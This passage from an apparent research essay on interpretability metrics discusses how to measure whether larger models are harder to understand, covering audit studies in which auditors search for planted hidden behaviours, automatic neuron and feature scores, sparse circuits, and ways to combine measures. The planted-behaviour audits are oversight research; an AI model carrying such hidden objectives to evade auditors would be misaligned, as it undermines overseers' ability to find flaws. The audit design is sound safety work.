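Every behaviour would appear at every size, so an easy behaviour couldn't make one size look easier to audit. The auditors would work through their four models in random order, so practice wouldn't favour one size either. They would not know how many models were clean, and the clean ones would provide a false-alarm rate for each size.

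A second set of auditors would do the same using only chat. The difference in success between the two groups would show how much looking inside the model helps. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* instead had the same people predict before and after seeing an explanation, and notes that little improvement is possible when people already do well without one. The planted behaviours should therefore be hard enough to find that auditors using only chat often fail.

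The researchers should also write down in advance what counts as finding a flaw. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) did this for 32 medical models. The AI auditor found the planted flaws in 96% of runs, but the study's researchers could not confirm many of the other problems it reported when they checked them against the model. A rule that counted only the planted flaws would have left out these unconfirmed reports.

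Such a study would be expensive but possible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 70% at the smallest size to 50% at the largest, researchers need about 90 audits of planted behaviours at each size. Because a quarter of the models have no planted behaviour, this requires 120 auditors, or 240 with the chat-only group. If each auditor does four audits of four hours each, they would work 3,840 hours in total. At $100 an hour, this would cost $384,000, which is 32 times as much as the vision study.

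AI agents could do the audits for much less money, though researchers would want human auditors at two of the model sizes to check that the difference is in the same direction.

A trend in success rates may have a different slope in percentages than in odds. Goyal and colleagues suggest a way around this. They vary an auditor's access to the model, number of queries and computing power, and trace which combinations reach the same level of success. Researchers could similarly give auditors different amounts of time and record how many hours they need to reach a success rate of, say, 70% at each model size. Hours have equal steps and a true zero, so a rise from 5 to 10 means the audit takes twice as much work.

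The design still can't cover behaviours that small models are unable to learn. Researchers could add those behaviours only at the larger sizes and draw a separate, shorter trend line for each, but a behaviour that appears only at the largest size would have a single point, which is too few to draw a line.

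## Trend lines across model sizes from automatic metrics

The audit study outlined above would cost several hundred thousand dollars and produce four data points. Automatic metrics can produce hundreds, because once researchers have chosen a formula, scoring another network takes only computing time. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having a language model describe a million features would cost $200.

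Large samples also make the curves smooth. The human study of nine vision networks covered 84 units per network, and a later automatic version covered about 84,000 on average. If scores vary as much between units as in the human study, the standard error falls from about 1.6 percentage points to about 0.05. But a bigger sample reduces only noise, so a formula that measures something other than how easy units are to understand will produce an equally smooth curve.

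### Descriptions of single neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated both explaining neurons and scoring the explanations. Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), describe the three language models involved. The subject is the model under study, such as GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). The explainer, GPT-4, reads passages that strongly activate one neuron and briefly describes what they have in common. The simulator, also GPT-4, uses only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

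Most scores were low. They were lower in later layers and dropped steeply as the subject model got bigger. OpenAI said the technique "works poorly for larger models", possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

The curve shows how well GPT-4's short descriptions predict the activity of single neurons, and another of the team's experiments suggests how much the scores depend on choosing neurons as the unit to describe. In one layer, the average neuron scored 0.147. When the researchers searched the same layer for directions that are easy to describe, the average rose to 0.718. These scores are correlations, so squaring them gives the share of the variance that the descriptions could account for, about 2% for the neurons and 52% for the directions. The comparison is biased toward the directions because the search selected them for their scores. Still, if larger models spread their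 features over more neurons, scores for neurons would fall with size even if the best directions stayed as easy to describe.

High scores are also weak evidence that a description is right. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the descriptions for GPT-2 XL. One of its tests uses prompts such as "The year after 1994 is". If a neuron represents years, replacing its activation with its activation from a prompt about another year should change the model's answer. Even the descriptions with the best scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little of the causal influence that the descriptions implied.

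### Every unit in 835 vision models

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the test in which people see images that activate a unit most and least, then choose which of two new photographs activates it more. A program rates how similar each new photograph is to each set of examples. Write *s*(high, top) for the similarity between the strongly activating photograph and the strongly activating examples, and so on. The formula computes

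evidence = [*s*(high, top) − *s*(high, bottom)] − [*s*(low, top) − *s*(low, bottom)]

and converts it into a probability of choosing correctly. The unit's score is the average probability over 20 pairs of photographs.

This formula has better support from human tests than most. Across the 14 conditions of the human study, its average scores correlated with people's at 0.98. For single units the correlation was 0.80, and noise in the human scores would have limited even a perfect formula to about 0.82. The researchers also used the formula to pick the easiest and hardest untested units in two networks, and 236 new participants did much better on the easy ones.

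They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Average scores per model ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate image classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5, whereas the human study, with its smaller sample, had found no clear relation. Accuracy depends on design and training data as well as size, so this is not necessarily a trend with size. Accuracy is associated with less than a third of the variation in scores between models.

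Much of the difference between models comes from units that score near chance. Suppose a model's readable units average 0.90 and its unreadable ones 0.52. If the unreadable share rises from 10% to 20%, the model's average falls from 0.86 to 0.82, although the readable units are as clear as before. How much that fall matters depends on whether someone needs to understand most units or all of them.

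Size and training can also have opposite effects on the score. Within networks, wider layers tended to score higher, as expected if width reduces superposition. But when Zimmermann and colleagues trained a single ResNet-50, its average score peaked at about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then declined as its accuracy improved. They suggest that simple detectors for colours and shapes are replaced by more complex ones. The number of parameters stayed the same throughout, so comparisons across model sizes have to control for the amount of training.

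The formula also has the same flaw as the human test, which people can partly pass by elimination. Suppose the strongly activating photograph is equally similar to both sets of examples, so the first bracket is zero. If all the weakly activating images show corn, the other photograph might have a similarity of 0.2 to the top examples and 0.7 to the bottom ones. The evidence is then 0 − (0.2 − 0.7) = 0.5, which gives the correct answer without any information about what activates the unit. Checking that the formula agrees closely with people cannot reveal this error, because people use the same clue.

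Another set of automatic measures shows a different trend. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores units on properties such as how clear a concept their example images show and how many different concepts they mix. Its user studies also found that the measures matched human judgements. Smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually scored lower on these measures, as did vision transformers. The two studies cover different models, so they may not conflict, but a formula that matches human judgements on one task does not settle the direction of the trend on another.

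### Counting connections

The models with few connections that Leo Gao described in defence of the ambitious programme are evaluated with a different kind of metric. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

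To score a model, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions. In one, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searches for the smallest circuit that still reaches a loss of 0.15, or about an 86% probability on the right completion, when everything else stays frozen at its average activation. They then count the circuit's edges, which are the nonzero weights that connect its parts, and take the geometric mean over the 20 tasks.

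Which model looks simpler can depend on the kind of average used. Suppose model A needs 10 edges for one task and 1,000 for another, while model B needs 40 and 400. The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, is 100 for A and about 126 for B, so A looks simpler. The ordinary averages are 505 and 220, so B looks simpler. Halving either count has the same effect on the geometric mean, so going from 10 edges to 5 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 500. A researcher who has to trace each edge by hand might value the second reduction more because it removes 500 edges instead of 5.

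Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with a similar loss on its training task. This held for target losses other than 0.15 too. Deleting the circuits badly damaged performance, which shows that the models rely on them.

With a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero shrank the circuits but made the model less capable. Wider models allowed better combinations of capability and small circuits. When the number of nonzero weights stayed the same, widening a model made it more capable and its circuits smaller.

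"Size" here counts all weights, including those set to zero. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has more possible positions for them and fewer connections per neuron. Ordinary networks gain nonzero weights as they grow, and Gao and colleagues say that going beyond tens of millions of them while keeping the circuits interpretable remains a challenge. Their models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability.

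The researchers call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and two circuits they worked through by hand show why. The circuit for quotation marks has 9 edges, while the one that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two needs only 4 in simplified form. Counting every connection of the main components, including those the task does not use, reverses the order, with 41 for the quotation circuit and 283 for the bracket circuit. The researchers hoped that someone could understand the quotation circuit without knowing the task in advance, but thought this would be hard for the bracket circuit.

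The best evidence that the researchers understood these circuits is that they correctly predicted a mistake. The bracket circuit averages a signal over all the preceding text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the signal and cause an error. It did, and very long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The researchers analyzed circuits in this detail for only three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each circuit took about a day.

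In a follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided choosing tasks. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for when each weight mattered. A weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text.

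| Model | Pass on the text used to write the rule | Pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The order is the same in both columns, which supports the claim that sparse models are easier to read. The size of the advantage is much less certain. For the two story models, which share a design, the advantage is a factor of 1.6 on the original text and 6.4 on new text. Even in the best model, most nonzero weights have no short description that holds up. The study compares sparse models with dense ones and does not measure a trend across model sizes.

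### Four curves from one family of models

The company Guide Labs has made the most explicit claim that interpretability improves with scale. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) added a module to language models just before the output. It rewrites the last layer's activations as the sum of three parts: over 33,000 known concepts with readable labels, unknown concepts that the model learns without labels, and a residual that neither covers. The model's score for each possible next token is therefore also a sum of contributions from these three parts.

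They measure four things:

- Concept loss is the error in predicting which known concepts a passage contains. Lower is better.
- Independence loss is how strongly the known and unknown parts depend on each other in a linear way. Lower is better, because overlap makes it unclear which part deserves the credit for an output.
- Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from known and unknown concepts, ignoring plus and minus signs. Higher is better.
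- Known concept alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a concept favours match its label. Higher is better.

Training directly minimises the first two quantities. It also penalises the residual, which pushes concept contribution up. Only alignment has no training loss. If the other three improve with model size, this therefore shows mainly that larger models get better at what developers train them to do. That is useful to know, since the training could have failed at scale, but it would be more surprising if networks became clearer without being trained to.

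Concept contribution can also be high when people understand little of what produces the score. If known concepts add 4 to a token's score, unknown concepts add 3 and the residual subtracts 1, the contribution is (4 + 3)/(4 + 3 + 1), or 0.875. If known concepts add 1 and unknown concepts add 6, the contribution is still 0.875, although most of the score comes from concepts that nobody has labelled. Madsen and colleagues note that removing the residual would raise the metric to 1 by construction, but they kept it because the model performed worse without it.

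They trained models of two designs with various amounts of compute, *C*, and fitted each metric *m* with

*m*(*C*) = *e* ± *A* × *C*^(−β).

Here *e* is the value the metric approaches with unlimited compute, *A* sets how far the small models are from that value, and β sets how fast the gap closes. The sign is plus for metrics that should fall and minus for those that should rise. For concept contribution in one design, *e* is 1 and β is 0.134, so ten times as much compute closes about 27% of the remaining gap.

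All four metrics improved with compute in both designs. The curves accounted for between 49% and 75% of the variance between models. A second kind of fit, which treats parameters and training tokens separately, accounted for 62% to 94%, though it also has five adjustable numbers instead of three. The researchers then used both fits to predict the scores of Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

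| Metric | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Predicting a larger model's metrics in advance is a demanding test, and three of the four predictions from compute look close, though how close depends on how the error is measured. The prediction for concept contribution was off by only 0.039, but the share left to the residual was 0.124, almost 50% higher than the predicted 0.085.

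The independence loss was lower than the compute curve predicted, but about two and a half times as high as the other fit predicted. The actual value also depends on more than scale. The loss rose sharply in the last third of the main training run and peaked at around 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attributed this to training schedules whose effect had not shown up in smaller trials. Partly to fix the problem, they trained the model on another 150 billion tokens with a revised recipe. The figure of 1.550 is for the model after this extra training.

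No single way of dividing a compute budget between parameters and training tokens is best for all four metrics, which is the most important finding for the scalar view. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a model with 1 billion parameters and 80 billion tokens needs about as much compute as one with 4 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. Concept loss and independence loss improve mainly with parameters, which favours the larger model, while alignment improves mainly with tokens, which favours the smaller one. The ranking of the two models can therefore depend on the metric, even though one team defined all four metrics for one family of models. A trend line plotted against compute alone hides this because it predicts the same score for both models.

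The models also differ in the share of their parameters that belongs to the concept module, which is about 89% in a model with 10 million parameters and 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues think this imbalance distorts the language-modelling loss of the smallest models, and it could also affect the interpretability curves.

The model did less well on one practical test than the metrics would suggest. Towards the end of the main training run, the researchers tried to make it write about a given concept by adding the concept's direction to its activations. This brought out the concept slightly more strongly than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2), but the quality of the writing fell from 1.59 to 0.97. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added the direction, and less common concepts were a particular problem. The model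 had not been trained on this task, so the result does not show that its concepts are wrong, only that good scores on most of the four metrics do not guarantee success at a task people want the concepts for.

### One question, two directions

The direction of a trend can depend on the method even when the question and the models stay the same. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave six language models lists of examples and asked which example had revealed the rule. For instance, "aa" becoming "aaaa" fits both adding two letters and doubling, but "vvv" becoming "vvvvv" fits only adding two. Nearly all the examples in a list were ambiguous, and a single decisive one identified the rule.

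Gradient-based methods measure how much a tiny change to each part of the input would affect the answer. They tended to find the decisive example less often in larger models. Asking the model which example was most informative tended to work better in larger models, especially on two of the six tasks. The choice of method could therefore determine whether larger models appear harder or easier to interpret.

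Any capable reader can see that "vvv" is the decisive example without knowing how the model reached its answer. A larger model may therefore just be better at the puzzle, and no better at reporting its own reasoning. Although larger models gave better answers, one model's own answers got worse when Ye and colleagues lengthened the list from 10 examples to as many as 100. The gradient methods held steady or improved.

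Their answer key also has a weakness. The most direct method, which removes each example in turn and checks the effect, worked best overall but was rarely perfect. Models often have a default rule. In one task, without the decisive example, Gemma 2 2B answered correctly 98% of the time when its favoured rule was the right one and 0.5% when the other rule was. When the default is already right, the decisive example may hardly affect the answer, so a method that correctly detects this loses points. If defaults get stronger with size, scores could fall for that reason alone. The six models also come from three families, which leaves too few sizes to fit a line.

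### How repeatable the scores are

A trend line needs scores that do not change much when researchers repeat the measurement in a slightly different way. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked this for automatic scores of sparse autoencoder features in Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B. They used four metrics:

- Simulation is the correlation that Bills and colleagues used.
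- Detection tests whether a language model can use a description to tell which passages activate a feature.
- Fuzzing tests whether it can tell if someone has marked the right tokens in a passage.
- Purity measures whether only text that fits the description activates the feature strongly.

They then changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A share below 0.5 counts as poor and one above 0.75 as good. Small negative values mean that the scores of the same feature agreed no better than chance. For Apertus 8B, the results were:

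| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Random choice of example passages | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Rewording a description had little effect on the scores, except for fuzzing. Drawing different passages from the same text changed the ranking of the features almost completely, so a list of the ten most interpretable features would look very different the next time. Together, such choices accounted for more of the variance than the design of the autoencoder did, on every metric and in both models. Score changes between collections of text are harder to interpret, since a feature for computer code may deserve a low score on an encyclopedia. But the scores also disagreed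 between two general collections of web text.

Trend lines use averages, which were steadier because noise from the random choice of passages mostly cancels out over hundreds of features. But changing the collection of text can shift all the scores together, and averaging does not correct for that. Across four collections, the average simulation score for Pythia 160M ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, while the average detection score only ranged from 0.66 to 0.69. If one team scores a small model on one collection and another scores a large model on a different one, the choice of text alone could create a gap of 0.14 in simulation scores.

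van der Ben and colleagues tested reliability and leave open whether the scores capture interpretability at all. They also did not compare model sizes. Their results are a reason to build a trend line only from scores that one procedure has produced, and to repeat the whole line with another collection of text.

### What each curve supports

The curves have different vertical axes, and their horizontal axes differ as well:

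| Source | Horizontal axis | Direction | Claim that the curve supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Size of the subject model | Worse | GPT-4's short descriptions predict single neurons less well in larger language models |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Accuracy at classifying images | Worse | More accurate classifiers have more units whose extreme images are hard to tell apart |
| Gao and colleagues | Total weights, including zeros | Better | Wider sparse models can do simple Python tasks with smaller circuits at the same capability |
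| Madsen and colleagues | Training compute | Better | Training for labelled concepts keeps working in models with more compute |
| Ye and colleagues | Parameters, in six models | Worse or better | Which method finds the decisive example most reliably may change with size |

These claims could all be true at once. Researchers cannot average them into an overall trend, however, because no two of them use the same score on the same networks. Researchers could find out how far the metrics agree by applying several to one model family, such as Pythia. They could measure detection scores, the size of pruned circuits and the accuracy of gradient methods, but not Guide Labs's metrics, which require a concept module that ordinary networks lack.

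## Profiles, partial orders and weighted indices in place of one number

Applying several metrics to the same family of models would give researchers a list of scores for each network. They could publish the list as it is, rank one network above another only where the scores agree, or combine the scores using weights.

### Profiles

A profile is a list of separate scores for the same thing. It is useful when measures conflict, as Guide Labs's metrics do when they favour different ways of spending the same compute. Barez and colleagues propose a profile with five dimensions:

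| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the parts that a method rates as important really have large effects on the behaviour? |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do those parts account for? |
| Stability | Do the findings stay the same with a new random seed, new settings or reworded inputs? |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it? |
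| Human interpretability | Can people understand the explanation and use it? |

Each dimension has several possible formulas. One of those for causal validity is

necessity = 1 − (performance with the parts switched off)/(normal performance).

Suppose a model picks the right closing quotation mark 90% of the time, but only 55% of the time when researchers switch off a proposed circuit. Based on raw accuracy, the circuit's necessity is 1 − 0.55/0.90, or about 0.39. But guessing between two kinds of mark would be right 50% of the time, so the model has lost most of its ability. If researchers count only accuracy above chance, the necessity is 1 − 0.05/0.40, or about 0.88. Even a single entry in a profile can therefore depend heavily on how researchers measure performance, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas are not the only reasonable ones.

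They want researchers to report all five dimensions because papers often present only favourable metrics and hand-picked examples. Few explanations do well on all five. For example, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

The five dimensions apply to methods and the explanations they produce, not to networks. The necessity score of 0.39, for example, describes one circuit for one behaviour. To compare networks, researchers would have to apply the same method to the same behaviour in each, and a low score could still mean that the method works poorly on that network.

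Profiles can be much longer. *Transparent AI* (2025) describes twelve properties of a good explanation, including correctness, compactness and coherence, and advises researchers to report several of them. A longer profile leaves out less but makes it harder to choose between two networks.

### Ranking only where the measures agree

One network dominates another if it scores at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. Ranking networks by dominance gives a partial order, in which some pairs can't be compared. If network A scores 6 and 4 on two measures and network B scores 4 and 5, neither dominates the other, but both dominate a network that scores 3 and 4.

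Colin and colleagues studied six vision transformers, which form 15 pairs, and dominance on their three measures ranks 11 of those pairs. ViT-S and ViT-B both dominate all four foundation models, DINOv3 dominates DINOv2 and SigLIP, and CLIP dominates DINOv2. ViT-B would also dominate ViT-S if ViT-S had not scored 0.001 higher for plausibility. Researchers should therefore decide which differences are small enough to treat as ties.

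Adding measures usually leaves more pairs unranked. If the measures were unrelated, the chance that one of two networks dominates the other would be 25% with three measures, about 6% with five and 0.05% with twelve. Among the vision transformers, one network dominates the other in 11 of 15 pairs, much more than 25%, because their three measures largely agree.

Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, consider ranking by dominance very conservative, and propose a method that can rank more pairs. In one of their examples, two classifiers have these accuracies and training speeds on four datasets:

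| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
| Classifier 2 | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

Each classifier performs better on two datasets, so neither dominates the other. But read from right to left, the results for classifier 2 match those for classifier 1 except that 0.99 replaces 0.96. Anyone who cares about the overall distribution of results, and not which dataset produced each one, should prefer classifier 2, however much they value speed.

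The same method could compare networks on a random sample of similar behaviours. It would be a poor choice if one column covered deception and another covered arithmetic, because which behaviour people understood well would then matter a great deal.

### Choosing weights

A weighted index multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, so any two networks are either ranked or tied. If the first measure has weight *w* and the second has weight 1 − *w*, A scores 6*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 2*w* and B scores 4*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 − *w*. A is ahead whenever *w* is more than one third. Reporting this cut-off can be more useful than choosing a weight, because people who disagree about the exact weight may agree that it is above one third.

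Different measures often have different units, such as percentages and numbers of connections, so researchers have to put them on the same scale before combining them. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* describes a common method called min-max scaling, which subtracts the lowest value from each score and divides the result by the range. The lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 (or 100).

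With equal weights, this method can make the ranking of A and B depend on which other network is in the comparison:

| Networks compared | A's index | B's index | Third network's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| A, B and a network at (0, 0) | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0 |
| A, B and a network at (14, 4) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the network at (0, 0), the first measure runs from 0 to 6 and the second from 0 to 5. A's scores become 1 and 0.8, while B's become 0.67 and 1, so A comes first. With the network at (14, 4) instead, the first measure runs from 4 to 14 and the second only from 4 to 5. A's scores become 0.2 and 0, while B's become 0 and 1, so B comes first even though neither A nor B has changed.

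The order reverses because each measure's range acts as a hidden weight. In the first comparison, one point is worth 1/6 on the first measure and 1/5 on the second. In the second comparison, one point is worth 1/10 on the first measure and 1 on the second, so B's one-point lead on the second measure outweighs A's two-point lead on the first. Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues, in *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators*, likewise found that changing only the upper and lower limits of the scales could noticeably change the ranking in indices that compare countries, such as the Environmental Performance Index.

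Researchers can prevent such reversals by fixing each measure's limits in advance. If both measures run from 0 to 10, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.45, whatever other networks are in the comparison. But if the second measure runs from 0 to 5, A and B tie at 0.70, so the limits need as much justification as the weights. Dominance avoids the problem, since a third network can't change how A compares with B.

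Combining ranks instead of scores does not solve the problem either, because the order of two models can then depend on which other models are included. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 language models on questions about world history by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and length of output. Claude 3 Opus came out ahead of GPT-3.5. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, put GPT-3.5 ahead. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude 3 Opus dropped in the speed ranking. Adding a model caused reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

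Another option is to compare networks two at a time and rank higher the one that does better on more measures. The result for each pair then doesn't depend on any other networks, but the results can form a cycle. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings can always avoid such problems while meeting a few basic conditions, such as not letting one voter decide everything. Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied this theorem to AI benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. Across 18 benchmarks, they found that the more the ranking of models differed between tasks, the more the combined ranking shifted in response to changes that should not matter.

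Gordienko and colleagues similarly found that voting always gave a consistent ranking when all three measures were versions of accuracy, and did so in 81% of cases when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency. A combined ranking is therefore most reliable when the measures already nearly agree, in which case a single measure would do almost as well. Interpretability measures would nearly agree if their scores passed the rank-one test.

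When the votes form a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model beats all the others. If none does, they suggest a shortlist, the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it. In a test on 80 datasets, voting gave a full ranking for 40, a single winner for another 21 and a shortlist for 18 of the rest. Someone choosing a network for its interpretability could use a shortlist in the same way, although these benchmarks did not measure interpretability.

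### Interpretability claims as estimates

Whichever of these options researchers choose, the scores they start from are uncertain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every claim about a network's workings as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions an explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure mistakes. The quantity they estimate is then

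error of an explanation = average gap between its answers and the network's true answers.

The questions can be about the network's ordinary outputs or about what would happen if someone changed part of it. Once researchers fix the questions and the kinds of explanation allowed, the lowest error that any allowed explanation can reach is a fact about the network relative to those choices. They could then compare networks by, for example, how well the best explanation in terms of linear features answers the same questions about each one.

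Researchers should also report whether other explanations do equally well. Suppose two units each copy the same yes-or-no input, and the network answers yes if either unit is on. A circuit with only the first unit gives the right output for every input, and so does one with only the second. If the questions cover only ordinary outputs, researchers should report that either unit is enough. But if someone forces the first unit on while the input is "no", the network answers yes, which the circuit with only the second unit fails to predict. Forcing the second unit on instead rules out the circuit with only the first, which leaves only the explanation that includes both units.

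The proposal also includes the comparison with random networks described earlier. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with BERT, an older language model. Simple classifiers trained on BERT's activations could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer. But their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable at any layer from that of classifiers trained on the activations of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The better-than-chance accuracy showed that the activations contained information about sentiment, but it was weak evidence that this information came from BERT's training.

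Researchers could choose questions that make their favourite explanation look good. The proposal does not prevent this, but it requires them to state which questions they chose, so readers can judge whether they care about the same ones. The proposal is also not meant for studies of what people understand, although success rates in those studies are estimates too. For example, if engineers find the planted flaw in 46 of 50 audits, their estimated success rate is 92%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 81% to 97%.

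### One threshold or several

Regulators and developers may object that a list of estimates with error bars does not settle whether to release a model. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes a similar dispute about indices that compare countries. "Aggregators" think a single figure can capture something real and is very useful for attracting attention from the media and policymakers. "Non-aggregators" would stop at the list of measures because they consider any choice of weights arbitrary.

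A yes-or-no decision does not require a single number. People may have to pass both a theory test and a practical test to get a driving licence, and nobody needs to average the two scores. A rule for releasing models could similarly require that auditors find at least 90% of planted objectives and raise false alarms on no more than 5% of clean models.

Separate thresholds also prevent a good score on one question from hiding a bad score on another. Suppose auditors find 98% of one kind of planted flaw and 62% of another. The model would pass a rule requiring an average of 80%, but fail one requiring 80% for each kind. The OECD handbook warns that an index can disguise serious failings in some dimensions.

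Using several thresholds has drawbacks. If a good model has an independent 5% chance of failing each of five tests by bad luck, it has a 23% chance of failing at least one. Small samples make it hard to show that a model has passed. For example, 46 successes in 50 audits do not establish a success rate of at least 90%, because the true rate could easily be 85%. Barez and colleagues also admit that thresholds may have little theoretical basis.

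These problems are not good reasons to prefer an index, because an index also needs a threshold and enough data, and someone has to choose its weights. If the list of questions leaves out the most dangerous behaviour, an index built from that list will too.

An index makes more sense when its purpose determines the weights. If a regulator can estimate the losses from a missed flaw and from a false alarm, it can combine the two error rates into an expected loss. That figure would help it decide, but a regulator facing different losses might rank the same models differently.

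### Reporting a trend

Claims about trends can be just as specific. If the audit study outlined earlier found that larger models were harder to audit, the researchers could report the result like this:

Engineers with a year's experience audited Pythia models of four sizes, using a sparse autoencoder with ten features per dimension. The share of audits in which they identified a planted behaviour within four hours fell from 70% at 70 million parameters (95% interval 60–78%) to 50% at 12 billion (40–60%).
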